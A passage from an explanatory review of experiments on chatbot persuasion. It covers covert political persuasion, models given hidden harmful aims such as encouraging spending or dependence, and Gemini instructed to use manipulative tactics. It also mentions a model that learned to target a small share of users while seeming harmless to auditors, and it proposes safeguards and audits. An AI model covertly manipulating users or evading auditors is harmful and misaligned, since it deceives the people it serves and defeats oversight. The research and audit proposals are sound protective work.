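Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference, but passing remarks also seem to be much less persuasive than sustained arguments. The topic came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added a news feature and suggested topics to create more openings. But the estimated effect on people who received a covert argument was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more openings heard more arguments without changing their views more.

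The difference in timing somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had seen the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, but the figure suggests that the effect of covert arguments also fades.

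People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it as much as the control group did and used it about as often, so a company couldn't rely on a drop in use to reveal the problem.

The result is reassuring about one restrained instruction on one political topic. It is less reassuring about advice, because a person who asks which bank account to open has already given the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and training a model to persuade can make it more effective.

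### Advice with a hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, discussed earlier, covers that situation. Each of its 1,035 participants chose an everyday question about money, work, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging spending or dependence on the chatbot, and others had a beneficial one, such as pointing out cheaper options or encouraging rest.

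Models with harmful aims moved people's beliefs about 10 points toward those aims on a 100-point scale. This shows that a model with a hidden aim can change what someone believes while answering an ordinary request for advice. Models with beneficial aims produced no detectable shift toward theirs. This difference doesn't prove that models are better at harm than at help, because people may have already agreed with most of the beneficial statements and had little room to move.

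*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), the largest of these experiments, examined how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they succeed. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had the covert goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive. The control group read information cards, which were also one-sided. Participants then reported their views and chose whether to act on them, including with money.

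The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior. The results differed between topics and countries, so the result of a safety test in one country may not hold in another. The model was not consistently more successful when it used the tactics more often, so a developer who counts suspicious phrases in transcripts could miss influence that works or flag influence that doesn't. The cards were also one-sided, so comparing them with the conversations shows roughly what a conversation adds to biased information, but not how much of the change came from manipulation and how much from ordinary argument.

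### What knowing the user added

Three of these studies randomly varied whether the system had information about the user. In the personal-advice trial, some versions of GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, questionnaire answers and a description of the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also made well-being at the follow-up slightly better than after advice given without the information, but not better than after talking about hobbies. Getting more people to follow advice isn't a benefit in itself, since tailoring bad advice to the user would do that too.

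When the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, giving it a profile of the user made almost no difference. Users' beliefs moved 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 points without it. Each group had only about 170 people, so the profile's true effect could range from roughly 4 points less movement to 5 points more.

In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information about themselves, but repeated use had more effect than personalization on how they saw the chatbot. The studies of experts and of covert persuasion didn't isolate the effect of knowing the user. The covert chatbot knew which side each person was on, and the AI that beat the debaters seems to have won mainly because of how many facts it supplied.

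The systems in these studies had profiles of their users, which are a poor substitute for an estimate of what someone believes right now. An assistant can know that a programmer is 34, conscientious and new to Python without knowing that they think a package is missing. None of these studies tested an assistant that infers a specific false belief, updates the estimate with each reply and chooses its next message accordingly, so the results don't establish that modeling users adds little, for good or ill. Such an assistant might help users much more than one that only has a profile, and it might also manipulate them much better if it had a hidden aim.

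### Showing users the model, the target and the change

One safeguard is to show users what the assistant assumes about them. The programmer can quickly read and correct a line such as "I'm assuming you think the package isn't installed." This works well for specific beliefs about the task, because users know what they think, but less well for judgments about personality, since a user may accept a flattering description that is wrong. The summary shown also has to match what drives the assistant's replies. A language model can write a plausible summary of a user and base its replies on something else, so designers should test whether editing the summary changes the advice, for example by deleting "beginner" and checking whether the assistant still explains how to install packages.

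An assistant can also ask the user to consent to the specific outcome it is steering toward. Asking "Do you want this fixed, or do you want to understand why it happened?" lets the programmer choose between two kinds of help. If the assistant might change what a person wants, the request should name the change, as in "I'd like to argue that you shouldn't take this job. Is that all right?" General consent is much weaker. Participants in the covert persuasion study knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, but they didn't know the topic or which position it would favor.

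Consent protects people mainly by letting them refuse, because knowing about an attempt at persuasion doesn't stop it from working. People rated the open conversation about basic income 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on intent to persuade, yet it still moved support by 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. A notice that appears once the argument has begun may come too late. Consent also assumes that users can judge the target in advance, which is hard for someone whose goals are still forming.

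Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors can look for a political slant by sending the same questions repeatedly. Comparing transcripts with the system's instructions, as *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* does for the career agent, reveals a system that disobeys. It wouldn't reveal the covert chatbot, which was following its instructions. Auditors also need test accounts with varied histories, because the model that learned from user feedback to target 2% of users would have looked harmless to an auditor posing as anyone else.

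Auditing belief change is more direct but needs many people. A company could give a random share of consenting users plain information instead of help fitted to them, then survey both groups. By the same rule of thumb as before, detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 14,000 people in each group, though asking about the belief beforehand reduces that number considerably. A large company could manage this easily, but an outside auditor would probably need access to the company's users. The assistant's forecasts can't replace the survey, because language models underestimate how much conversations change people's beliefs.

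Good help can change a user's beliefs a lot, so auditors need a record of the goal the user agreed to in order to judge the change. They should also measure beliefs that the help had no reason to affect. After a conversation about the package error, the programmer should know which environment is active. If the programmer has also become more eager to pay for the company's hosted service, auditors should find out why.
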